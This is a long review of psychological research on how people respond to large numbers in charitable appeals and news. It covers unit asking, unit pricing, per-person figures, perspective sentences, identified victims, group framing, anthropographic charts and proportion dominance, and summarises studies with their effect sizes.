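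The size of the increase is less certain. Karlsson and colleagues report mean donations of $15.03 with unit asking and $8.25 without it, a ratio of 1.82. Their main analysis used logarithms, which limit the influence of a few very large answers, and the mean logarithms were 1.15 and 1.00. On their scale, a mean logarithm of 1.00 implies a mean donation of at least about $9, so $8.25 can't be the mean of the same answers. The logarithms suggest that typical donations rose by about 40%, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to Simmons's smaller estimate.

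They also counted how many people in the unit-asking groups changed their answer between the first question and the second.

| Cause | Gave more for 20 than for 1 | Gave the same | Gave less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Koalas | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Forest fires | 41% | 53% | 6% |

Evidently, not everyone feels pressure to be consistent. Even with both numbers in front of them, 36% of those who read about the children gave no more for 20 than for one, and 59% of those who read about the forest fires gave no more for 20 places than for one. Some of them may have entered zero both times, which would be consistent. Others may have had a fixed sum in mind for charity and offered it at the first opportunity.

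### Why one group size is not enough

All of these experiments compare two ways of asking about a single group, so they can show that unit asking raises a, the overall level of giving, but not whether it changes b.

Suppose the kindergarten class had 200 children instead of 20. If donors adjust their answer to the number of children, the unit-asking group's donations might keep rising at the rate seen between one child and 20 (b = 0.4). If the first question only puts people in a more generous mood, or makes them feel they should raise their answer by some amount, their donations might rise with group size as slowly as the control group's (b = 0.06). The amounts below for 200 children are calculated from these assumptions, because nobody ran that experiment.

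| | 20 children | 200 children |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | $18 | $21 |
| Unit asking, if donors adjust to the number | $49 | $122 |
| Unit asking, if it gives a single boost | $49 | $56 |

Both explanations fit the original result exactly, because they differ only in the last column. To distinguish them, a study would need to test several group sizes and assign different people to each combination of group size and way of asking.

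Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*. They also devised an extension, sequential unit asking, that should have been more likely to make donors sensitive to scope. Donors answer a series of questions in which the number of recipients rises step by step to the full group. Baron had recommended a similar remedy for surveys, asking people to state a value for each of many quantities so that they could hardly overlook the quantity.

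Across four donation studies with 2,045 participants, Maier and colleagues found no evidence that people gave more to larger groups. Both kinds of unit asking raised donations by roughly the same amount whatever the group size, an effect they call a "single one-off boost". The sequential version, in which donors work up to the full group in stages, raised donations more than the original version in three of the four studies, so it may be the better way to raise money. But donors who work up in stages apparently end at about the same amount whether the full group is large or small.

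Failing to find a slope doesn't prove that the slope is zero, because the studies could have missed a weak one. Still, four studies are considerably better evidence on this point than any number of experiments with 20 children.

A fifth study, with 537 participants, had a different result. Maier and colleagues used a contingent valuation design instead of asking for donations, and people's answers responded to scope under every way of asking, so the effect can't be attributed to unit asking in particular.

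The difference may arise because a donation is only a contribution. Twenty dollars buys the same presents whether the class has 20 children or 200, so a donor who thinks about what the money will do has little reason to give more to the larger class. In a valuation survey, the amount usually represents the value of solving the entire problem, so the size of the problem matters. If this explanation is right, insensitivity in the donation studies would be partly reasonable. But Baron and Greene tested a version of this idea in surveys and found no support for it. They told people that the size of the good was fixed and that it would be provided only if more than half of respondents were willing to pay at least their share of the cost. This removed the reason to think of the payment as a contribution but did not make people more sensitive to quantity.

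### One project or two

Unit asking can also backfire. In three experiments published in 2023, 3,442 Americans imagined working for an international aid organisation and evaluated projects to treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They rated each project's importance, priority and worthiness of financing, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. In the first two experiments, the unit-asking groups first rated a project that would help one person (three adults in one group), then a larger project in another village. The control groups rated only the larger project or, in one case, two projects of the same size.

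| Experiment | People the larger project would help | Control | Unit from another project | Unit from the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 child and 3 adults | 71.9 | 67.1 | |
| 2 | 20 children | 81.9 | 76.2 | |
| 2 | 20 adults | 77.6 | 70.8 | |
| 3 | 20 children | 82.1 | 79.8 | 87.3 |

In the first two experiments, people who had already considered a smaller project were less motivated to support the larger one, the reverse of the usual effect. A further comparison in the second experiment, with a mixed group of 5 children and 15 adults, showed no difference.

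The researchers then noticed that earlier donors had known about the whole group of children when they answered the question about one child. So in the third experiment, one group of participants saw the outlines of 20 children, one in a different colour, and rated the importance of helping that child before rating the project for all 20. Their ratings were higher than the control group's. Another group repeated the two-village procedure, and their ratings did not differ reliably from the control group's.

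This is hard to explain as anchoring alone, because a first answer about another village should be just as good an anchor. The researchers suggest that a separate project seems to use up part of a budget, or leaves people feeling that they have already done their share. When the one child belongs to the larger group, the first answer is only a step towards helping that group. Johnson and Finkel's experiment complicates this account. They asked what the United States should spend to prolong one American's life before asking about 100 lives, without saying that the one was among the hundred, and found a clear increase. People may have thought of all the lives as one group because all were American, but this explanation came after the result.

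The third experiment is also weaker evidence for unit asking than the ratings suggest. Participants stated the highest cost they would accept for the project, and these amounts did not reliably increase in any of the three experiments. The researchers considered the amounts too erratic to trust, partly because few people know what an aid project should cost. A score that stops at 100 also can't test for proportionality, because a person who gives one child 80 can't give 20 children 1,600. The project in the third experiment always helped 20 children, so the result covers motivation at only one group size and doesn't measure b.

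Reversing the order of the questions would help show why unit asking works. If people try to be consistent, those who first value the whole group should later value one member at the group's value divided by its size. If it works because thinking about an individual arouses sympathy that carries over to the others, starting with the group should remove most of the benefit.

### Selling help by the unit

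Some charities divide their help into units and ask how many a donor wants to fund. UNICEF Canada, for instance, offers a set of measles vaccines for C$18 and a water pump for C$455. *How to Design the Ask?* (Diederich, Epperson and Goeschl, 2022) compared this approach with a plain request for money. Each of the 8,673 participants had earned $90 in an online task and had a 1% chance that their decision about donating it would take effect. The donations paid for a nutritional paste for malnourished children, which cost $1 per child for a day and $30 for a month.

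People who could give any amount of money donated $26.94 on average. Those who chose a number of daily rations donated about 10% less ($24.25), and those who chose a number of monthly rations donated 57% more ($42.35).

In a unit scheme, unlike a plain request, donors learn the cost of a unit, choose a number of units instead of a sum of money, and can fund only whole units. Diederich and colleagues added these features one at a time to separate their effects.

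| Feature added | Daily ration ($1) | Monthly ration ($30) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the cost of a unit | about −$5 | about −$3 |
| A choice of units instead of dollars | about +$3 | about +$18 |
| Whole units only | little change | little change |

So the price alone made people give less. Diederich and colleagues suggest that donors treated the cost of one unit as an anchor or as the amount the charity expected, since they tended to give exactly that. Donations rose when people chose how many units to fund. People like whole numbers, and they mostly funded whole rations even when they could fund fractions, which explains why a rule against fractions added so little. Any whole-dollar gift buys a whole number of $1 rations, but a single $30 ration costs more than the average donor gave under the plain request. The preference for whole units didn't explain all of the increase, and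 Diederich and colleagues think that naming the rations also made the effect of a donation more vivid.

Both unit schemes priced food at a dollar a day. A donor who cared only about how much food the money bought would have given the same amount under either scheme, yet the average donation bought 24 days of food when the unit was a day and 42 when it was a month. Donors seem to have focused on the number of rations and given too little weight to the size of each. Unit schemes can therefore raise money through a form of scope insensitivity, much as unit asking does. These results do not measure b directly, because Diederich and colleagues did not vary how many children needed food.

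The practical advice from this research is that charities should use large units to raise the most money and small units to recruit the most donors. The effect of unit size may not matter to a charity, but it would matter to a donor comparing two charities, because the one that prices its work by the month could attract more money for the same work.

### Per person and per day

A third approach is to make the number smaller without changing the question. In 2022, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues reported that people have trouble distinguishing millions from billions when they judge government spending. When the researchers rescaled the figures to thousands or less, for example by stating them per person, people ranked programmes by cost more accurately and responded more to the ratios between the costs.

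Dividing a programme's cost by the population differs from asking about one child because it preserves the relative size of the totals. In a country of 340 million people, a $500 million programme costs about $1.50 per person and a $20 billion programme costs about $59. The second is still 40 times as expensive, and the amounts are now in a range where people can perceive the difference. A price per death prevented, by contrast, divides each total by its own number of deaths, which removes the difference that respondents were supposed to judge.

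Per-person figures help readers compare totals only if they are divided by the same number of people. A city that spends $100 per resident may be spending far less in total than a country that spends $5 per resident, and a reader who sees only the per-person figures could easily get the order wrong. Dividing also puts the cost on the scale of a household bill, much as a perspective sentence would, but readers still can't tell from it whether $59 is a sensible price for the programme.

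Chandran and Menon found in 2004 that people felt more at risk from a health hazard, and were more concerned about it, when its toll was given per day instead of per year. They attribute this to a day seeming closer and more concrete. The finding shows that daily figures can raise concern about one hazard, but not that they help people tell larger hazards from smaller ones. A hazard that kills 5,000 people a year kills about 14 a day, and one that kills 50 a year kills about one a week. If both tolls are given per day, the first is still 100 times the second. But a campaign that gives its own hazard's toll per day while others use years will make that hazard seem worse than it is relative to the others. An agency that wants the public to compare risks should use the same period for all of them.

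## Do familiar comparisons make large numbers easier to grasp?

A perspective sentence is a short restatement of an unfamiliar number using a familiar quantity, ratio or rank, for example by comparing a country's area to that of Texas. Like a per-person figure, it replaces a number few people can picture with an easier one. There is good evidence that perspective sentences help readers remember and estimate numbers, but much less that they make people's concern or giving depend more on the size of the numbers.

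### Where people put a million

On a metre-long line from 1 thousand to 1 billion, 1 million belongs one millimetre from the left end. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on lines covering similar ranges. About half spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put 1 million roughly in the middle, which on the metre-long line is 500 times too far from the left end, and spaced numbers evenly within each half. They seemed to treat thousand, million, billion and trillion as equally spaced.

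People who do this can still compare numbers that share a scale word, such as "million". Elizabeth Landau reported in Nautilus in 2017 that they made up about 35% of participants and were good at comparing 2 million with 800 million. But many of them treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical, and writing out the zeros didn't help.

Number words also affect people who place numbers well. A later study, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that the answers of most or all participants jumped near the boundaries between thousands, millions and billions. Accurate participants emphasised the differences between numbers within a category, while inaccurate ones pulled their answers towards its centre, which would put 100 million and 900 million too close together.

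Matthews and Chesney (2011) showed in *Straightening Up* that not knowing a single value can produce a similar pattern of errors, so such errors need not mean that the mind registers large numbers more faintly. They had students at the University of Notre Dame place ordinary numbers on a line that ran from 0 to 0.999 × 10^4.5. The upper end is about 31,600, but most people in pilot tests took it for roughly 10,000. The students spread the numbers below 10,000 over most of the line and squeezed the rest in at the end, and a logarithmic curve fitted their answers about as well as a straight line did. After they saw one slide that marked the position of 16,000, about halfway along, a straight line fitted their answers almost perfectly.

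So one reference point can correct a distorted scale, at least when people already understand the reference. The students had no difficulty with the number 16,000, but a reader with no sense of how large a billion is may need more help. *Dealing with Big Numbers* reports that an exercise called hierarchical alignment, in which learners fit each scale inside the next larger one, improved estimates of times and distances beyond human experience. Newspaper readers are unlikely to do such an exercise, so a writer has to put the reference point in the sentence.

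### From a number to a sentence

A writer can change a large number's unit or express it as a ratio or rank. The mathematician Steven Strogatz changes the unit when he explains that a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion seconds is almost 32 years. A budget cut can be described as 5% of the total, which is a ratio, and a city's crime rate as the third-highest in the country, which is a rank.

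Suppose an article says that seasonal flu kills 36,000 people in an average year. This is a test sentence from Chaganty and Liang (2016), in *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, who built a program to generate comparisons. The steps for turning it into a perspective sentence are:

1. Find a familiar quantity in the same unit. About 2.6 million people died each year in the United States at the time.
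2. Bring it closer in size to the original number, because people's sense of scale weakens when one quantity is more than about ten times another. Dividing by 365 gives roughly 7,100 deaths a day.
3. Divide the original number by the reference. 36,000 / 7,100 is about 5.1.
4. Round and write: flu kills about as many people in a year as die in the United States from all causes in five days.

Chaganty and Liang's program did this by multiplying together facts from a store of 142, including the population of Texas and the length of a lunch break. For the flu sentence, it ranked a quarter of the people who die worldwide in a day first, the five-day comparison second, and a third of the number of people who work at Microsoft third. All three are arithmetically correct, but the Microsoft comparison does little to help someone judge whether flu is a serious problem. Some combinations made no sense,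 such as the rubbish Americans produce in a minute multiplied by a number of employees.

### What readers gain

The main evidence that perspective sentences work comes from *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016). The researchers had crowd workers write these sentences for numbers from online news articles, then tested them in three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 participants. The sentences substantially improved people's ability to recall measurements they had read, estimate ones they had not, and detect errors in measurements the researchers had altered.

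One of the articles said that Americans own almost 300 million firearms. The sentence that crowd workers rated most helpful added that this is about one for every person in the country. A reader who forgets the 300 million but remembers "one each" can work out the total from the population. If the total were misprinted as 3 billion, that would mean about ten guns per person, which most readers would find suspicious.

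The comparisons improved comprehension, though part of the gain may come from giving readers something easier to remember. Barrio and colleagues tested only a few of their comparisons, so one that a busy journalist makes up might well help less.

In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) investigated what makes some comparisons better than others, in experiments with over 1,000 participants. They compared the areas and populations of countries with those of US states. To find out which states people knew well, they asked them to estimate the states' sizes, then used the answers to build a statistical model that chose comparisons. The comparisons improved comprehension, and the benefit lasted six weeks, so it can't be explained by participants repeating a sentence they had just read.

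A good reference is one whose *size* people know, not just one whose name they recognise. Landau reports that participants had a good feel for the areas of Texas and California. Microsoft's Bing search engine adopted some of this research and described Afghanistan as about the size of Texas, which is easy for an American to use. It also described Argentina as about ten times the size of Nevada, which requires the reader to know the size of a less familiar state and then multiply. Americans tend to underestimate the areas of Western states, according to *You probably underestimate the populations of Eastern states*, a Decision Science News blog post about the research. Someone who thinks Nevada is a third smaller than it is will also underestimate Argentina by a third.

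Familiarity also depends on the audience. The astronomer Priyamvada Natarajan told Landau that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the Sun than of an ounce.

Comparisons can also help with more abstract quantities. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, used them to explain how large a treatment's effect is relative to the variation between individuals. Analogies with familiar differences, such as the difference in height between people of different ages, substantially reduced misunderstandings and could be as helpful as a precise statistic.

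### Finding comparisons automatically

Writing a good comparison by hand takes time, and a large newspaper prints many thousands of numbers. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) evaluates three ways to produce comparisons automatically for sums of money.

A simple rule divided every sum by the US population. For a crowdsourced list, 118 people suggested 145 objects with a known price, 247 others rated them for helpfulness and familiarity, and 202 more checked the prices. Only 34 objects remained. The most elaborate method was a model that searched 4,228 reference quantities, mostly from Wikidata, for one that suited the sentence. It favoured quantities that were close in meaning to the sentence and that people were likely to know, as estimated from visits to Wikipedia pages.

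Cao and colleagues then asked 62 people to imagine they were writing news articles. For each of 17 sentences, participants saw three comparisons, one from each method, and could add one or none.

| Method | Comparison for a $100 million cut in the US military budget | How often participants chose the method, across all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Per-person rule | About $0.30 per person in the United States | 24% |
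| Crowdsourced list | About the cost of a private high-end jet | 17% |
| Model that uses the sentence | About 0.01% of the US military budget | 24% |
| No comparison | | 35% |

The simple rule did as well as the elaborate model. Participants chose it more often as the sums grew, while the popularity of the other two methods did not depend on the size of the sum. This matters because people most need help with the largest numbers, and the crowd found it hardest to think of familiar objects for those numbers.

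Cao and colleagues conclude that combining all three methods works better than using any single one, because participants added a comparison 65% of the time when they had three to choose from. The experiment can't quite show this. Someone who picked the private jet might have accepted the per-person figure if it had been the only option, so 24% probably understates how often people would use the rule on its own. More importantly, the experiment measured which comparisons people liked, and readers may not learn most from the comparison a writer likes.

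In a follow-up study, Cao and colleagues asked about 50 people to explain their choices. A quarter of the answers mentioned relevance to the article, about as many mentioned familiarity, and 15% mentioned a connection to the participant's own life. Some people wanted no help, including one who considered $1.5 million already easy enough to understand.

The language model in this system could only measure how similar two pieces of text were. Cao and colleagues suggested that more sophisticated models might write the comparisons directly, and any current chatbot will do so on request. That removes most of the work of writing them, but someone still has to check the reference figure and find out whether readers know it.

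### Does better understanding change judgments?

Landy and colleagues also had their participants evaluate imaginary political scenarios. People who spaced the number words evenly were more optimistic than the others about strategies that would achieve very little. They may have misjudged the proportions. A plan that saves $1 million towards a $1 billion shortfall covers a thousandth of it, but someone who puts 1 million halfway to 1 billion may think it covers about half. A poor grasp of large numbers may therefore distort political judgment, but the finding is a correlation, and people who place numbers accurately may differ in other ways, such as education.

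A good comparison should help if the misunderstanding causes the misjudgment, but reference information can also shift every answer in the same direction. The polling firm YouGov asked Americans what percentage of adults belonged to various groups, and gave some of them figures to show how many people a percentage represents. Their estimates generally fell, which made them more accurate about small groups, such as transgender people and gun owners, and less accurate about large ones, such as pet owners and car owners. In the formula for sensitivity, this looks more like a change in a, the overall level, than an improvement in b.

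Better comprehension does not necessarily lead to more concern. A review, *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, notes that giving people numbers can increase comprehension and trust while reducing overestimates of risk. A charity that compares the size of a problem to something familiar may therefore find that donors had thought the problem was bigger.

The studies by Barrio, Riederer and Cao measured comprehension and preference, so they can't show whether comparisons restore sensitivity to scale. As with unit asking, testing that would take an experiment that varies the number of victims as well as the wording.

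Familiar comparisons may also fail to convey how much larger one number is than another. The usual advice is to choose a reference close in size to the number, so different numbers get different references. As the COVID-19 death toll rose in the United States, politicians and journalists compared it with the September 11 attacks (about 3,000 deaths), then with American losses in the Vietnam War (about 58,000) and then with those in the Second World War (about 400,000). Each comparison tells the reader that the toll is about equal to one national tragedy. Someone who feels much the same about all three tragedies will feel much the same about all three tolls, even though the last is more than 130 times the first.

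Using the September 11 attacks as the reference throughout would give multiples of 1, about 20 and about 130. This keeps the proportions intact but makes the comparison harder to understand, because 130 is well outside the range of multiples that people handle comfortably. People may also respond to the comparison partly because they remember the attacks, which could raise concern about a toll of any size without making that concern more proportionate.

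### Making the same number look larger or smaller

Fifty-eight thousand deaths is about 20 times the toll of the September 11 attacks, and roughly the number of Americans who died of all causes in an ordinary week before the pandemic. Both comparisons are accurate, but a government would probably use the first if it wanted to close schools and the second if it wanted to keep them open. The comparison with American deaths in the Vietnam War has a further problem, because those deaths occurred over many years and the pandemic reached the same total within a few months.

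A sum of money can also look large or small depending on what it is compared with. The US National Science Foundation received about $7.5 billion in 2016. Landau points out that this was only 0.2% of federal spending, but also between a third and a half of the reported cost of the proposed wall on the Mexican border. Dividing by a large total nearly always makes a sum look small, and people prone to proportion dominance will be especially easy to persuade this way.

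Some of Cao and colleagues' participants described this happening to them. One thought $2 billion sounded outrageous for housing athletes but, after a comparison with the country's routine spending on athletes, could see why others might not find it wasteful. Another saw a sum restated as $400 per person and said that was a lot. Neither had learned whether the money was well spent.

A writer who wants to inform readers can reduce the problem by using the same reference for every hazard or programme in an article, and by giving two references when one alone would be slanted. Choosing a reference that bears on the decision also helps. For a legislator considering a $100 million cut in the military budget, the price of a private jet is irrelevant, and knowing that the cut is 0.01% of the budget is only a little more useful. It is more important to know what the armed forces would have to give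 up and what else the money could buy.

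## Does it help to present many victims as one group or as individuals?

A writer can keep the number of victims the same and change how they are presented. For example, a charity could present eight sick children as one family, or show each child's name and picture. Both strategies respond to compassion fade, the reported decline in concern or help as the number of victims rises. The evidence for compassion fade is weaker than its fame suggests, so both strategies may help less than expected.

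### One child against eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem how much they would give to save either one sick child or eight. In both cases the hospital needed 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug, and the eight children would either all receive it or all go without. Some students read no personal details, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph. The researchers cut the pictures of single children from the group portrait of all eight.

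| What students learned | Mean offer for one child (shekels) | Mean offer for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Without details, people offered almost the same amount for one child as for the group of eight. With a name and a photograph, the single child received nearly twice as much as the group, which gives a b of about −0.3. The offer for the group came to about 5 shekels per child, although the same total would have saved eight times as many lives.

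A later study in the same paper used real money. Seventy-eight students each earned 10 shekels for taking part and could put any amount in a sealed envelope for children with cancer. Those who read about one identified child gave 6.37 shekels on average, and those who read about eight gave 3.22. Those who read about the single child also felt more distress (5.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), but no more sympathy.

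These experiments were small, with about 30 students per group in the first, and the answers varied widely. In 2019 another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, of hypothetical donations, with 2,003 Americans online, and published the results in 2024. The team excluded 168 people under rules it had set in advance. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much they would give. They offered around $3 whether they read about one child or eight, and names and photographs made no reliable difference. The interaction between the number of children and the personal details had a partial eta squared of 0.062 in the original study and 0.001 in the replication.

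The $5 limit may have hidden some of the effect, since many participants offered the full amount. But the limit didn't apply to their ratings of distress and sympathy, which were also about the same for one child and for eight.

The replication found no decline, but it also found no sensitivity to scale. Eight children in danger drew no more money, distress or sympathy than one, so b was close to zero rather than negative. The researchers point out that this still violates proportionality.

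A meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019), gives more support to compassion fade. It combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual help. The studies contained 95 samples averaging about 140 people, and samples of that size often miss small effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. If journals were also less willing to publish null results, the combined estimate would overstate how much larger groups reduce helping.

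Results outside the meta-analysis also vary. On the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see several appeals at once, campaigns for larger groups raised more money, though with diminishing gains. The audience may matter too. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) found compassion fade for endangered animals only among non-environmentalists.

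So people who see a single appeal often fail to give more for a larger group, and sometimes give less. The failure to give more is better established and harder to correct. A technique that only stops concern from falling as the group grows would leave b at zero.

### Too little feeling, or too much?

Psychologists have offered two main explanations for the decline in compassion as the number of victims grows. Paul Slovic and others argue that the feelings behind compassion are limited, and that a crowd never arouses much feeling because it is harder to imagine and pay attention to than a single person. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed instead that people hold back their feelings for a large group because they expect its suffering to be overwhelming or expensive to relieve.

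The explanations imply different remedies. If crowds arouse too little feeling, an appeal should make the crowd resemble an individual or draw attention to individuals within it. Careful reasoning might also help. If people suppress their feelings, an appeal should make helping look affordable, or delay the request for money until compassion has had time to develop. Cameron and Payne add that encouraging people to deliberate could backfire, because they may talk themselves out of compassion. Their theory also implies that eight vivid portraits could be worse than none, because the portraits could increase the distress people expect to feel.

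To test this, they showed students in North Carolina photographs of children in Darfur, labeled with the children's names. In the first experiment, 120 students saw either one child or eight, and half of them expected to be asked for a donation later. Students who expected no request felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = 0.05). Those who expected a request felt slightly less for eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The effect of the number of children differed significantly between the two groups of students (p = 0.03), so expecting a donation request seemed to matter.

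In the second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Students who said they were good at managing their emotions reported being less upset about the larger groups, while those who said they were poor at it showed no reliable difference. Feelings for the larger groups never rose sharply and then fell, so Cameron and Payne infer that the students who were good at this prevented the emotion from developing.

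In the third experiment, 112 students were told how to handle their feelings. Those told to adopt a detached attitude felt less upset about eight children than about one by the second half of the minute (p = 0.03). Those told to let themselves feel whatever came were about as upset in both cases, so even this instruction, the closest the experiments come to testing a remedy, did not make students more upset about the larger group. Among students who saw eight children, those told to be detached were not reliably less upset than those told to feel (p = 0.32). That comparison should have shown a clear effect if suppressing feelings were lowering concern for the group.

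Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated Cameron and Payne's first experiment, this time with 1,177 Americans. One of the researchers was Slovic, whose explanation Cameron and Payne had challenged. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned that they would be asked for money, and the warning did not change the size of the difference (p = 0.91).

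The warning only slightly changed whether people expected a donation request. About 67% of those who were warned expected one, but so did 59% of those who weren't, evidently because photographs of children in a war zone look like a charity appeal. Hagman and colleagues therefore also sorted participants by what they had expected, but the predicted pattern still didn't appear. People who expected a request felt slightly *more* compassion. Hagman and colleagues acknowledge that their replication doesn't bear on the other two experiments, but those were small.

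In the replication, compassion rose with the number of children, so people can sometimes feel more for a group than for an individual. Given an imaginary $25, 52% of participants would have donated something, but neither the share who would donate nor the average amount differed reliably between one child and eight. A remedy that increases compassion may therefore not increase donations.

Across their studies, Butts and colleagues found that people expected to feel less good about helping larger groups and thought their help would have less impact, but group size had no significant effect on empathic concern. Neither explanation fits this result well. If the result is right, much of the problem lies in what people think a donation can achieve, and changing how the victims are presented may do little about it.

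### Presenting the victims as one group

The case for presenting victims as one group rests on entitativity, the degree to which people perceive several individuals as a coherent group. People see a family as more of a unit than strangers at a bus stop, for example. Kogut and Ritov draw on earlier research showing that people expect an individual to be coherent, so they pay closer attention to information about one person than about a loose collection of people, remember more of it and form more extreme judgments. A group that looks like a single unit might therefore receive some of the attention that an individual gets.

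Smith, Faro and Burson (2013), in *More for the Many*, found that people donated more to children in need when the children formed a family than when they had no stated connection. People also gave more to endangered animals shown moving in unison. The researchers argue that people judge victims more extremely when they see them as a unit, so they feel more liking and concern for likeable victims and give more.

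Presenting victims as a unit can also work against them. Smith and colleagues found that it had the opposite effect when the victims shared negative traits. Grouping therefore amplifies whatever the audience already thinks of the victims. An appeal for a family of orphans can probably rely on goodwill, but a charity appealing on behalf of prisoners, or of refugees in a country where many voters resent them, might do better to stress how the people differ from one another.

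The category used to unite the victims can also reduce how much people offer to give. In the 2019 replication of Kogut and Ritov's study, American participants offered less for sick children described as Russian than for American children, by 0.24 standard deviations, and less than for children about whom they knew nothing, by 0.19. Nationality clearly identifies victims as a group, but it also makes some donors aware that they don't belong to it.

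Even where grouping raises donations, it may not make them increase with the number of victims. Suppose donors would give $10 for one child and $5 for eight unrelated children, which puts b at about −0.33, the value from Kogut and Ritov's real donations. If calling the eight a family doubles the gift to $10, b rises to zero. Donors no longer give less to the larger group, but only because they now treat eight children much as they treat one. They might well give the same $10 to a family of four. As with unit asking, a comparison at one group size can't show whether donations increase with the number of children, so an experiment would have to vary that number in both kinds of appeal.

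Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, give a more specific reason for doubt. Participants chose between saving a larger number and saving a larger proportion of the things at risk, which animated displays showed moving either independently or together. In two studies, proportions influenced choices more when the things moved together and so looked like a group.

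Suppose one programme can rescue 300 penguins from a colony of 1,000, and another can rescue 200 from a colony of 250. People who think of the penguins as individuals have a reason to prefer the first programme because it rescues more of them, but people who think of each colony as a group may prefer the second because it saves most of a colony. Choosing the second saves 100 fewer penguins, though it could be defensible if a colony needs a minimum number to survive.

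Movement in unison therefore raised donations in one set of experiments and strengthened proportion dominance in another. Grouping is safest when the help reaches the whole group, because then no low proportion puts donors off. In most large problems, though, a donor can help only a fraction of those in need, and a charity that presents 2 million refugees as one group makes its 5,000 tents look like a tiny share of what the group needs. It might be better to present each camp or village as its own group, as long as the charity also says how many there are.

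The argument for grouping assumes that people respond more strongly to a single coherent unit than to a collection. A leading example was the contrast between one child and eight, but the large replication did not find that contrast. Families could still attract more help for other reasons, such as the thought of siblings losing one another, but the failed replication makes large and lasting gains from grouping less likely.

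### Making each person visible

The opposite strategy is to keep the large number and show the individuals who make it up. A memorial does this by listing every name, and a newspaper can print a portrait of each person who died.

In Kogut and Ritov's first study, students who knew nothing about the eight children offered 44 shekels, while those who saw each child's face and name offered 43. In the second study, the identified group received 30 shekels and the unidentified group 45, though this difference was not significant. The large replication also found no benefit from identifying the group's members. The trouble with groups therefore seems to be more than difficulty picturing their members, since names and photographs should have helped with that.

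Eight may be a poor number for this strategy because it is too many faces to study closely and too few to seem like a large group. A chart can show hundreds of people at once. Designers sometimes replace the bars of an ordinary chart with human figures, each representing one person or a fixed number of people, hoping readers will remember that the data describe lives. Researchers call these charts "anthropographics".

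In a series of online experiments with human rights data, Jeremy Boy and colleagues found in 2017 that charts made of human figures did not arouse substantially more empathy than conventional ones. In 2021 Luiz Morais and colleagues tried a stronger version, a chart that combined several design techniques, including details about the individuals. In two experiments with large samples, participants saw either this chart or a plain bar chart and allocated hypothetical money. The richer chart had at best a small effect on their allocations. Morais and colleagues think that such an effect could still be worth having in a very large campaign, where a slight increase per reader adds up, but it is too small to reduce insensitivity to scale by much.

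Comparing a drawing of people with a bar chart also mainly tests whether the drawing raises concern. To measure b, researchers would have to vary the number of victims in both formats.

Drawn figures might do better on such a test than a family portrait, because if every figure is the same size, ten times as many victims take up ten times the space. A reader comparing two charts can then see the ratio without reading a number. An appeal about one family or one village omits this ratio unless the text states it. But a bar chart also shows the ratio, so the figures would have to add something beyond length and area, and the small effects found so far suggest that any such benefit is small.

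The advantage shrinks as the toll grows. A page can hold 500 recognisable people but not 5 million, so each figure has to stand for 10,000. The chart then keeps the proportions but no longer shows anyone in particular. A designer could enlarge one figure and tell that person's story next to the total, but the statistics might weaken the story.

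## Does showing what a contribution achieves reduce the sense of futility?

In a meta-analysis of compassion fade research by Butts and colleagues, people expected their help to make less difference to a larger group. A big problem can discourage them in two ways. Their contribution may seem negligible compared with what the problem requires, which researchers call drop-in-the-bucket thinking. Or they may accept that it does some good but get less satisfaction from giving because they are thinking about everyone it won't reach. Charities can respond to both by describing a concrete item that a gift pays for, such as a mosquito net, and saying less about the size of the problem. Concrete details can raise donations, but there is little evidence that they make donations increase with the number of people affected.

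### Help as a share of the need

Proportion dominance is a convenient way to study drop-in-the-bucket thinking, because researchers can keep the number of victims saved constant and change only the size of the victims' group. In *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) asked whether people prefer high proportions because they feel more sympathy for the victims or because the help seems more useful.

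In the first of two experiments, 168 students read six short descriptions of emergencies and rescue projects. *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect* (Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, 2012), a conference poster that apparently describes the same experiment, gives the example of a project that can save 10 birds out of either 12 or 60. Each student read three descriptions in which the project could save a high proportion of the victims and three in which it could save a low proportion. One group of 48 said how strongly they would support each project. Another 48 rated each project's usefulness, their sympathy for the victims and the victims' right to help.

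| Rating | Scale | High proportion saved | Low proportion saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the project | 0 to 6 | 4.59 | 3.99 |
| Usefulness of the project | 0 to 4 | 3.25 | 1.80 |
| Sympathy for the victims | 0 to 4 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Victims' right to help | 0 to 4 | 2.65 | 2.53 |

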